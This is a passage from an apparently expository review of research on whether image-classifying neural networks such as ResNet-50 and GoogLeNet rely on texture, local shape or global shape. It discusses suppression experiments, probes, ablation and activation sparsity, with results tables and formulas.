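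Twenty people saw the photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise. They chose from written category names, because the researchers suspected that the silhouette-like icons in the original study had made people more likely to answer by shape. Each person saw only one version of any photograph. Twelve networks classified the same photographs, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%.

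The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the accuracy after the change, as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| Tested | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
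| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the textures, but nearly three quarters when the researchers shuffled the small pieces. Shuffling the small pieces also reduced people's accuracy the most, but far less than the network's. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after this shuffling. The CLIP model, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

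Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that the conflict test may have counted reliance on local shape as texture bias, since style transfer also copies small contours and parts from the texture photograph.

The pattern also holds beyond the 16 categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling the small pieces. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls, whose patterns survive cutting and rearranging fairly well. When the researchers weakened two cues at once in another experiment, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

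### Does suppression remove only the intended cue?

A larger loss of accuracy can mean that a network relies more on a cue or that the researchers damaged that cue more. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods by measuring fine detail and contours. At almost the same settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left fine detail at 52% of its original level, on average. Shuffling 36 pieces left contours at 18%. These percentages describe different properties, so we can't compare them directly, and they don't show that the two changes were equally severe.

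Shuffling also creates sharp seams between the pieces. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. With an 8×8 grid, the seams alone reduced the score of the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4×4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. As Burgert and colleagues point out, the seams therefore can't explain the whole loss, but they may explain up to about half of it. The copied seams also interrupt some contours, so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of the seams from the effect of broken contours.

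The filter has the opposite problem, because it leaves some texture behind. A zebra's stripes have strong edges, so the filter largely preserves them. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the stripes are still a texture, and so is a heap of bottles whose glass the filter has smoothed. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" to mean repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and their filter mainly removes the last two. A small loss of accuracy after filtering therefore shows that the networks can often do without fine detail, but not that they can do without texture as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

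Burgert and colleagues' results for global shape agree quite well with the 2018 study's texture hypothesis. The basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy without fine texture and 83.2% after they rearranged large pieces of the object, so by this measure it relied slightly more on texture than on global shape. The two studies' results are compatible despite their conflicting titles, because the 2018 study measured which cue networks followed when shape and texture conflicted, while Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lost when one cue was disrupted. Their most important new result concerns local shape, which the original hypothesis didn't cover.

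BagNets can classify most of ImageNet from patches only 33 pixels wide, so pieces 37 pixels wide still contain a lot of useful information. The large loss with small pieces shows that an ordinary ResNet-50 can't make good use of this information once the pieces are out of order. Apart from the trouble with seams, this suggests that the network relies on structures wider than a single piece, such as the longer arcs that curve detectors respond to.

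### A comparison at matched levels of damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare the cues after damaging them equally. They first showed that Burgert and colleagues' contour measures can't provide a common scale, because moving a photograph five pixels sideways lowers those measures considerably even though the object is just as easy to recognise.

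They instead described every image with simple hand-designed features, and compared how far apart the categories were with how spread out the images were within each category. If $J_c$ is the ratio of these two quantities after change $c$, and $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ratio for the original photographs, the damage is

$$D_c=1-\frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with an ordinary Gaussian blur and weakened shape by warping the photographs, which avoids the seams that shuffling creates. They tested five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, a later member of GoogLeNet's family. At similar values of $D_c$, all five lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, for these two kinds of change, the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

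However, matching the damage may not be the main reason they disagree with Burgert and colleagues. Even when each change was applied at a single setting, without matching the damage, InceptionV3 kept 66.5% of its accuracy after blurring and 70.0% after bending, while ResNet-50 kept 64.1% and 72.3%. Much of the reversal could therefore come from replacing the filter with a blur and the shuffling with bending. Blurring softens contours as well as textures, and bending leaves many small parts recognisable.

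The damage scale also depends on the chosen features. Jiang and colleagues fitted the scale to the same 800 clean photographs they used as the baseline, which probably exaggerates how well separated the categories were in that baseline. They acknowledge that their method doesn't isolate the two cues perfectly. It is still unclear whether standard convolutional networks depend more on fine texture or on local shape, because the answer changes with the method of removing each cue.

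### Can networks use the arrangement of the parts?

The most consequential objection is that the conflict test treats shape as a single cue. When a network fails to recognise the cat with elephant skin, the test can't show whether the network missed the small contours of the ears or how the ears, back and legs fit together. Several groups have therefore tried to change the arrangement while keeping the parts, or to change the parts while keeping the arrangement.

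Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*) first tested networks on silhouettes filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. Shape had some influence on how the network classified man-made objects, but little or no influence on how it classified animals. Networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, although they recognised some plain silhouettes.

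The successes with silhouettes seemed to support the opposite view. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that trained networks were sensitive to very small differences in shape and explained human judgements of shape better than most earlier models. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from Baker's group, the networks in the 2016 study classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly.

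But a silhouette contains the outlines of ears and paws as well as the whole animal, so a network may recognise it from these details alone. To test this, Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. In one version they scrambled the parts but kept many of the local edges, and in the other they preserved the global shape. They concluded that the networks had access to some local shape features but not to global shape. This fits the findings of Kubilius and colleagues, because a network can be very sensitive to the details of a contour without using the overall shape.

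In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. This keeps most of the local contour but breaks the overall form. They reported the result in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. Doshi and colleagues note that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

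Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, used photographs instead. For each of 2,400 ImageNet pictures, they generated two scrambled versions that matched its texture statistics but not its layout. People had to pick the odd one out of the three. For a network, the researchers took the features $F$ from its last layer and chose the image with the largest average distance from the other two,

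$$D_i=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot F_j}{\|F_i\|\,\|F_j\|}\right).$$

People picked the original picture in 85.5% of trials and an ordinary ResNet-50 picked it in 69.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures picked it in only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape bias of all the models tested. Maps of the pixels that most affected a network trained this way often highlighted a single detail that survives a change of style, such as an owl's eye. Training against misleading texture can therefore make a network better at using stable local details instead of global shape.

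This test measures whether the last layer distinguishes a layout from a scrambled one, not whether the network uses the layout to name the object. A network might also pick out the original because the two synthetic images share some flaw. This may be one reason a vision transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images scored 93.7%, higher than people. But if such flaws helped the networks, the stylised ResNet-50's weak result is even more striking.

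### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues devised the strictest test of whether a network uses the arrangement of an image's parts to name an object. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly, so a network whose answers didn't depend on the arrangement would give the same answer twice and fail. The dataset has 72 pairs and nine animal categories, so independent random guesses would get both pictures right in about 1.2% of cases.

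ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.7% of the pairs. The table lists this result beside those from the odd-one-out test. The studies used different trained copies, so the table is more reliable for the general pattern than for exact differences.

| Tested | Original picked as the odd one out (%) | Both anagram pictures named correctly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4 | 16.7 |
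| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 52.6 | little or no gain |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | | 5.5 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B), trained on class labels | 54.8 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP vision transformer (ViT-B) | | 77.8 |
| DINOv2 vision transformer (ViT-B) | | 61.1 |

The BagNet result serves as a control. A network could in principle succeed by recognising small features where two pieces meet, without using their arrangement, but the BagNets can detect such features and still did very poorly. ResNet-50 did better than the BagNets, so it probably uses the arrangement to some extent. The pictures also look like paintings on a grey background, and this unfamiliar style may have lowered ResNet-50's score.

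Style alone is unlikely to explain the results, because SigLIP and the transformer trained on class labels have similar accuracy on ImageNet (about 75% and 76%) but very different scores on the anagrams. The best models trained on images paired with text, like SigLIP, or on images without labels, like DINOv2, came close to human performance. Doshi and colleagues found that stylised training, training against tiny adversarial changes, and keeping only the most active units all raised the shape bias but hardly improved anagram recognition. Across the 86 models, shape bias predicted anagram recognition only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64.

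### What survives for each network?

ResNet-50 has been tested the most. It classifies the conflict pictures by texture more often than by shape, loses much of its accuracy when local shape is broken up, and recognises few objects from the arrangement of their parts alone. With better training it loses less accuracy when the pieces move, but stylised training doesn't make it good at using global shape. The main evidence that VGG-16 can do without global shape is its high accuracy on scrambled pictures in Brendel and Bethge's experiment. Vision transformers vary too much with their training to generalise about them.

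Older papers often use "texture bias" for two claims at once. One is that networks make little use of global shape, which is well supported for ResNet-50 and several other convolutional networks. The other is that they rely on surface patterns instead of contours of any size, which the conflict test couldn't establish with textures like the heap of bottles. The ambiguity persists in newer work. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) describes texture bias as prioritizing local, high-frequency patterns over global shape. In many of these papers, "local bias" would be a safer term.

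The cue-conflict test is still the main direct evidence about GoogLeNet. Burgert and colleagues didn't include GoogLeNet in their suppression experiments, and InceptionV3 has a different design and was trained separately. We therefore don't know how much of GoogLeNet's texture preference comes from surfaces such as fur, and how much comes from the small curves and parts that the test's texture images also contained.

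## Does shape information reach the final layers, and is it used there?

The texture-bias experiments described so far record a network's answers. If a network labels the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, information about the cat's shape may have been lost before the last layer, or it may have reached that layer but been given too little weight. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activations to distinguish these cases. Most of this work used AlexNet and ResNet-50 rather than GoogLeNet.

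### Reading the shape category from a frozen network

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used linear probes on the 1,200 conflict pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had made. They ran each picture through a network trained on ImageNet, kept the network's weights fixed, and recorded the activations $z$ of one layer. The probe then assigns category $m$ the probability

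$$p_m=\frac{\exp(u_m\cdot z+c_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp(u_j\cdot z+c_j)},$$

and training adjusts only the probe's own weights $u_m$ and constants $c_m$. One probe learned to report the shape category of each picture, and another learned to report the texture category. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover the category, but not that the network computes that sum. In the toy network from the first section, a probe could output "cat" correctly every time while the network output "elephant".

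The table compares the accuracy of probes on the last convolutional stage with the answers the same networks gave. The figures are percentages of the conflict pictures.

| Network | Shape, read by probe | Shape, chosen by network | Texture, read by probe | Texture, chosen by network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 77.9 | 19.3 | 65.6 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 80.9 | 44.9 |

In both networks, the probe recovered the shape about four times as often as the network classified by it. For texture, the ratio was about two. The probes had an advantage because they had been trained on conflict pictures and the networks had not. But this advantage applied to both cues, so it doesn't obviously explain the larger gap for shape.

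Shape became harder to decode near the output. In AlexNet, the probes identified shape more accurately than texture throughout the convolutional layers, although their accuracy for texture rose with depth. In the two fully connected layers that follow, accuracy fell for shape and rose for texture. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell when the network averaged each unit's activation map over all positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers of these networks remove shape information.

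The averaging step in ResNet-50 can only limit what a linear probe can do. A probe on the averages computes

$$c_m+\sum_k u_{m,k}\,\bar a_k=c_m+\sum_{x,y}\sum_k\frac{u_{m,k}}{49}\,a_k(x,y),$$

which is also a probe on the full maps, except that it must give a unit the same weight at all 49 positions. The drop therefore suggests that some of the readable shape information lay in where the units responded. GoogLeNet averages its maps in the same way, so it may lose some shape information there too, but Hermann and colleagues didn't test it. AlexNet has no such averaging step, so the drop in its fully connected layers must have another cause.

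The accuracy for shape may be somewhat inflated. For each test, the researchers held out one of the ten shape photographs and one of the three texture photographs, apparently in every category. Their test set contained about 40% of the pictures, which is the share that uses at least one held-out photograph ($1-\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{2}{3}=40\%$). If they built it that way, about three quarters of the test pictures had a shape photograph that the probe had already seen with other textures, while only about one sixth had a familiar texture photograph. The probes could then have learned to recognise particular cats, and the comparison between the two cues would favour shape.

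Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each conflict picture, they found the five pictures with the most similar activations, excluding any made from the same shape or texture photograph. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, these neighbours matched only the texture category for 60.5% of the pictures and only the shape category for 4.3%. A trained probe can find shape information in ResNet-50, but the similarity between its activations for different pictures mostly follows texture. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the figures were much closer, 12.6% for texture and 10.2% for shape.

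Hermann and colleagues also trained another linear classifier on AlexNet's last convolutional layer, to name ImageNet classes in ordinary photographs. Its shape bias on the conflict pictures was 33.2%, compared with 29.8% for AlexNet's usual three final layers. Those three layers therefore seem to explain little of AlexNet's texture bias. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs learns to favour texture even when its input contains plenty of shape information.

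### How many dimensions encode shape?

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They applied five textures to photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which people have marked the outline of every object, and made two kinds of image pairs. A shape pair shows the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair shows photographs of different categories in the same texture.

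If unit $i$ encodes shape, its activations $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the two images of a shape pair should rise and fall together. The researchers measured this with the correlation

$$\rho_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i^a,z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i^a)\operatorname{Var}(z_i^b)}}.$$

They summed the correlations over all units in a layer, separately for shape pairs and texture pairs. A softmax then converted these two scores and a baseline score for everything else into shares of the layer's dimensions.

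By this estimate, 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture. These numbers don't count units directly. The method uses a softmax, which never produces a zero, so shape would receive some dimensions even if no unit encoded it. The method assigns 276 shape dimensions even to a BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide, which can't represent the shape of a whole object. The two images in a shape pair also share small contours and background layout, so a unit can count towards shape without encoding an object's overall form. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices in the method, and regard comparisons between networks as more reliable.

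The comparisons agree with the behavioural results. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class, had 536 shape dimensions and 477 texture dimensions. The table shows the estimates for each of ResNet-50's five stages, as percentages of that stage's dimensions.

| Stage | Shape, trained on ImageNet | Texture, trained on ImageNet | Shape, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Texture, trained on Stylized-ImageNet |
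|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 23.3 |

The two networks' percentages are nearly identical until stage 4, and most of the difference appears in stage 5. This suggests that stylised training mainly changes how the later layers use similar early features. But early stages with the same percentages can still contain different features, so the estimates don't prove that the early layers stayed the same.

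The estimates for AlexNet support what Hermann and colleagues found with probes. The share for shape rose from 17.0% in the first convolutional layer to 21.7% after the last one, then fell to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer. The share for texture fell from 35.0% to 23.8%, then rose to 30.6%. In an AlexNet trained on stylised pictures, shape ended at 26.0% and texture at 21.5%. The loss of shape in AlexNet's last layers therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

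*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) extended these estimates to a large pool of models. It reports a correlation of −0.91 between the numbers of shape and texture dimensions in the second-to-last layer, with models gaining about as many of one as they lost of the other. Some of this trade-off comes from the method, because the shares for shape, texture and everything else must add up to 100%. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a network has to give up texture features to gain shape features.

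### How well can a frozen network reveal an outline?

Naming the shape category doesn't require the whole outline, since an ear or a wheel may be enough. Islam and colleagues therefore trained a small read-out network on the frozen activations to mark which parts of a photograph belong to an object. In a harder version, the read-out also had to label each part with the object's category. They scored the overlap between the predicted region $P$ and the true region $T$ as

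$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|},$$

averaged over the kinds of region. A perfect prediction scores 100%.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 79.8% at marking outlines with a three-layer convolutional read-out. Training the entire network for the task raised the score only to 82.2%. A network with random weights scored 58.0%, so a read-out can find a good part of the outline without learned features beneath it. Training on ImageNet still adds a lot of useful information, even though it never rewards marking outlines.

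The outlines became readable earlier in the network than the categories. With a simpler, one-layer read-out, the outline score was 44.7% in stage 1, 59.6% in stage 3 and 70.8% in stage 4, then stayed about the same in stage 5. The score for outlines with categories was 10.9% in stage 3, 33.9% in stage 4 and 50.9% in stage 5. A read-out that combined all five stages scored 77.3% for outlines, so the early stages held some information about outlines that the last stage had lost or made harder to read.

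Most of this information appeared early in training. After 10 of 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures), the outline score was already 77.1%, compared with 79.4% at the end. Islam and colleagues express this as 97% of the final score. But the random network scored 58.0% without any training, so the first 10 epochs produced about 89% of the improvement. Shape information therefore doesn't seem to arrive too late for the network to learn to use it.

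But an outline in an ordinary photograph is often also a border between two textures, so a read-out could find a cat by marking where the fur stops, without using any feature that represents the cat's shape. Islam and colleagues' tests on stylised photographs, whose textures had been replaced, suggest that something like this happens. The ImageNet network scored only 45.7% on outlines and 8.5% with categories, while the network trained on stylised pictures scored 60.3% and 26.4%. The read-outs had presumably learned from ordinary photographs, so the unfamiliar style may explain some of the decline.

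On ordinary photographs, the stylised network was slightly worse at outlines than the ImageNet network (76.4% against 79.8%), despite its much higher shape bias. A network can therefore become more likely to classify by shape without encoding outlines more completely. This fits the previous section's evidence that stylised training can favour stable local details.

### Removing units from the network

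Probes and read-outs can't show whether the network uses the information they detect. One way to test this is ablation, which usually means setting a unit's output to zero and checking whether the network's classifications change.

The most relevant example in InceptionV1 comes from Olah's 2020 tutorial. When his team removed the unit that detects a right-facing head with a neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This unit belongs to the circuit that treats left- and right-facing heads separately, and the result suggests that orientation matters for classification. Removing a unit that responded only to fur would presumably have affected animals facing either way.

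However, the tutorial describes the result in one sentence. It doesn't report how many pictures the team tested, how far accuracy fell, which labels the network gave instead or how well it still recognised left-facing animals, so we can't tell whether the unit was essential for recognising right-facing animals in general or only changed the answer in some close cases. The example also doesn't involve conflicting textures. It is good evidence that a shape-related unit can affect the network's output, but weak evidence about how much shape usually matters.

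Studies of other networks give fuller results, but disagree about whether units with clear preferences are important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. The score is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes.

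Morcos and colleagues then ablated units in three networks and measured how much overall performance fell. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units hurt performance no more than removing unselective ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less, with a correlation of −0.43. They conclude that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm performance.

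This conclusion doesn't transfer easily to curve detectors. Clocks, wheels and bottles all contain curves, so a curve detector would probably have low class selectivity, however precisely it responds to curves. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for features. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network also came mostly from the early layers, where removing the less class-selective units did more damage. If anything, that fits the idea that general-purpose units such as curve detectors are important.

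In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test but also measured the loss of accuracy in each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy can barely change even when removing a unit has a large effect on some classes.

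For more than half of the units in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points. The more class-selective a unit was, the larger its maximum drop across classes tended to be. Chance must account for some of these maximum drops, because each is the largest of 365 differences, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, because removing random directions in the same layer produced smaller maximum drops. On average, removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

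Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos and colleagues that class-selective units matter little for overall accuracy, but the two groups disagree about what follows from this. I think Zhou and colleagues have the better argument on whether a trained network uses such units, because a unit that detects beds should be judged mainly by how removing it affects accuracy on bedrooms.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise a further objection to ablation. A network's other weights have adapted to each unit, so removing a unit doesn't show whether the network needed to learn it. Removing a unit may also do little damage even if the information it carries is essential, because other units carry the same information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such redundancy, along with units that matter for most classes, only a few, or none.

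Instead of removing units, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective. They minimised

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity in the network. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. In a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lose only about 2%. Increasing selectivity made performance worse in every case.

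These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a trained network can depend on its bed detector to recognise bedrooms even if different training would have spread the same information over many units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) likewise treats the single-unit experiments as evidence about trained networks only.

None of this work ablated curve detectors. In the closest experiment, by Ukita (2018) and summarised by Leavitt and Morcos, removing units with a strong orientation preference reduced accuracy more than removing units with a weak one. Curve detectors also prefer particular orientations, so they may be important for accuracy too. But the experiment didn't measure whether the network followed shape or texture.

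### Keeping only the strongest responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, changed the shape bias of existing networks without retraining them. In a chosen layer, they kept only the $K$ strongest responses in each unit's map and set the others to zero:

$$a'_k(x,y)=\begin{cases}a_k(x,y)&\text{if }|a_k(x,y)|\text{ is among the }K\text{ largest in the map,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

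Keeping only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in AlexNet and VGG-16 considerably raised the networks' shape bias on the conflict pictures, to a level that matched or exceeded that of the vision transformers in the comparison. The best settings reached human levels for a few shapes, such as bottles and clocks, but results varied widely between categories.

The weights stayed the same, so these networks gave a larger share of shape answers without learning new shape features. They already had enough shape information, and it could reach the output and determine the answer once the weaker responses were removed. This is more direct evidence than a probe can provide, because the network's own final layers produce the answers.

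But Kim and colleagues pointed out that the shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. Deleting 80% or 90% of a layer's responses could easily do this, so we would need separate counts of shape and texture answers to know how much the networks' use of shape improved.

Li and colleagues propose that strong responses carry structure and weak ones carry mostly texture. To test this, they generated images that matched the texture statistics of VGG-16's activations, with and without the strongest responses. The images made without the strongest responses lost much of their recognisable structure. The researchers judged this by eye, but the result fits the finding that the curve unit 3b:379 responds most strongly to clear curves and only weakly to most other things. In the earlier example of a unit with 10 strong responses to curves and 100 weak responses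 elsewhere, keeping only the top 10 would raise curves' share of the activation from 60% to 100%. In a photograph without curves, however, the same rule would keep the strongest of the weak responses.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks from the start with this restriction in one layer, using two sets of ten ImageNet classes. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The stylised pictures have textures from unrelated images.

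| Training | Set 1, ordinary | Set 1, stylised | Set 2, ordinary | Set 2, stylised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 87.8 | 49.3 | 81.3 | 52.4 |
| Strongest 20% kept | 89.4 | 55.4 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Strongest 20% kept, each replaced by their average | 84.9 | 56.8 | 75.5 | 53.1 |

Keeping the strongest responses improved accuracy on both kinds of picture. The version in the last row preserves the positions of the strong responses but not the differences in their strength. On stylised pictures from the first set, it did as well as the version with the original values, which suggests that the positions carry much of the useful information. On stylised pictures from the second set, it was barely better than standard training, so the evidence is mixed.

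The restriction applies to every unit in a layer, including those that detect fur or colour, so the experiments don't show which features caused the change or whether curve detectors contributed to it.

### The missing test of the curve detectors

None of these studies removed or amplified InceptionV1's curve detectors and then measured how the network classified images whose shape and texture conflict. Hamblin and colleagues used a similar technique, but they tested whether pruning preserved a chosen unit's responses rather than the network's classifications.

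A convincing version of the experiment would remove the curve features that Gorton found as well as the ten known curve units, so that the network had no substitute. It would also remove other groups of units with similar total activation for comparison, since any large deletion can damage a network.

Researchers would then have to count shape and texture answers separately. If shape answers fell and texture answers stayed the same, the curve detectors would mainly support decisions by shape. If both fell, the detectors would also help the network recognise textures. Amplifying the curve responses would test whether they have too little weight. If that produced more shape answers, the network would already have a usable path from curves to object shapes. If it didn't, the later layers might lack such a path, or the stronger signals might have disrupted them.

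## How can a network with shape circuits decide by texture?

Without that experiment, any explanation of how InceptionV1 can build shape circuits and still classify by texture relies on indirect evidence. There are four main possible explanations. The last layers may give shape too little weight. Averaging over positions may discard the arrangement of the contours. The curve detectors may cover too little of an object to represent its shape. Later units may also use curves to recognise textures as well as shapes.

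### Texture can outweigh shape

The first explanation needs only a weighted sum. Let the score of each animal be

$$\text{score}=S+1.5\,T,$$

where $S$ is the strength of the evidence from shape and $T$ the strength of the evidence from texture. The numbers in this example are invented. An intact cat has $S=T=2$.

| Picture | Cat score | Elephant score | Answer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Intact cat | 5 | 0 | cat |
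| Cat with elephant texture | 2 | 3 | elephant |
| Cat's shape alone | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Intact cat, shape features removed from the network | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Cat with very clear contours ($S=4$) and elephant texture | 4 | 3 | cat |

The shape features respond as strongly to the cat with elephant texture as to the cat with its own texture, but the network classifies the first image as an elephant. When there is no texture, the same features are enough for the network to identify the cat.

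Removing the shape features doesn't change the answer for the intact cat, though it would slightly lower the network's confidence. With only these two classes, the softmax would give the cat 99.3% before the removal and 95.3% after it. A researcher who checked only the answers on ordinary photographs would therefore miss what the features do. For the cat with very clear contours and elephant texture, the removal would change the answer to elephant.

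In this model, the network decides a conflict by shape whenever the cat's $S$ is more than 1.5 times the elephant's $T$. $S$ and $T$ vary between pictures, so a network with fixed weights will decide some pictures by shape and others by texture. GoogLeNet could therefore have a shape bias of 31.2% without switching between two strategies.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Tartaglini and colleagues made the background texture of conflict pictures fainter. As the texture faded, trained networks increasingly classified by shape. In the model above, fading the texture corresponds to lowering $T$ while $S$ stays the same.

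GoogLeNet's last layer computes a weighted sum, but nobody has shown that its inputs divide neatly into shape and texture. Probes recovered much more shape information from AlexNet and ResNet-50 than the networks' answers reflected. This suggests that GoogLeNet also underuses shape information, but nobody has tested this. If it does, the shape features may respond too weakly rather than have weights that are too small, because doubling a feature's activation has the same effect on the score as doubling its weight.

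### What averaging over positions loses

GoogLeNet averages each unit's map before it computes the class scores, which can lose information about how the parts of a shape are arranged. For example, suppose an image has four positions, and four curve units each detect a different quarter of a circle. In one arrangement, the four arcs form a circle. If each arc moves to the diagonally opposite position, the arcs bulge towards the middle and form a four-pointed star.

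| Position | Arc in the circle | Arc in the star |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | top-left quarter | bottom-right quarter |
| Top right | top-right quarter | bottom-left quarter |
| Bottom left | bottom-left quarter | top-right quarter |
| Bottom right | bottom-right quarter | top-left quarter |

If a unit's activation is 1 where it finds its arc and 0 elsewhere, every unit has the same average in both pictures:

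$$\bar a_k=\frac{1+0+0+0}{4}=\frac14.$$

A classifier that receives only these averages must give the circle and the star identical scores.

The average still reflects the arrangement of the arcs if a unit detected that arrangement before the averaging. For example, a circle detector could have a weight of 1 for each arc in its correct place and a constant of −3. The circle matches all four arcs, so the detector's input is $4-3=1$. The star never matches more than one arc, wherever the detector is centred, so the input is at most −2 and the output is 0. The average of the detector's map is therefore different for the two pictures.

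This works only because the ReLU turns negative inputs into zeros. Without it, and ignoring the borders of the image, the detector's average output would be

$$b+\sum_c\Big(\sum_\delta w_c(\delta)\Big)\bar a_c,$$

where $w_c(\delta)$ is its weight for unit $c$ at offset $\delta$. This expression depends only on the averages $\bar a_c$, which are the same for both pictures.

The example is illustrative, but the averaging step is part of GoogLeNet's published design. The network also has units before that step that detect some arrangements, including circles and oriented dog heads. We don't know whether any units detect the arrangement of a whole cat.

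Averaging can't be the general cause of texture bias. VGG-16 passes its final maps to fully connected layers, which can weight each position differently, but it had the lowest shape bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared in their main experiment. AlexNet doesn't average its maps either. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, averaging may add to a bias that has other causes.

### How curve detectors can describe a texture

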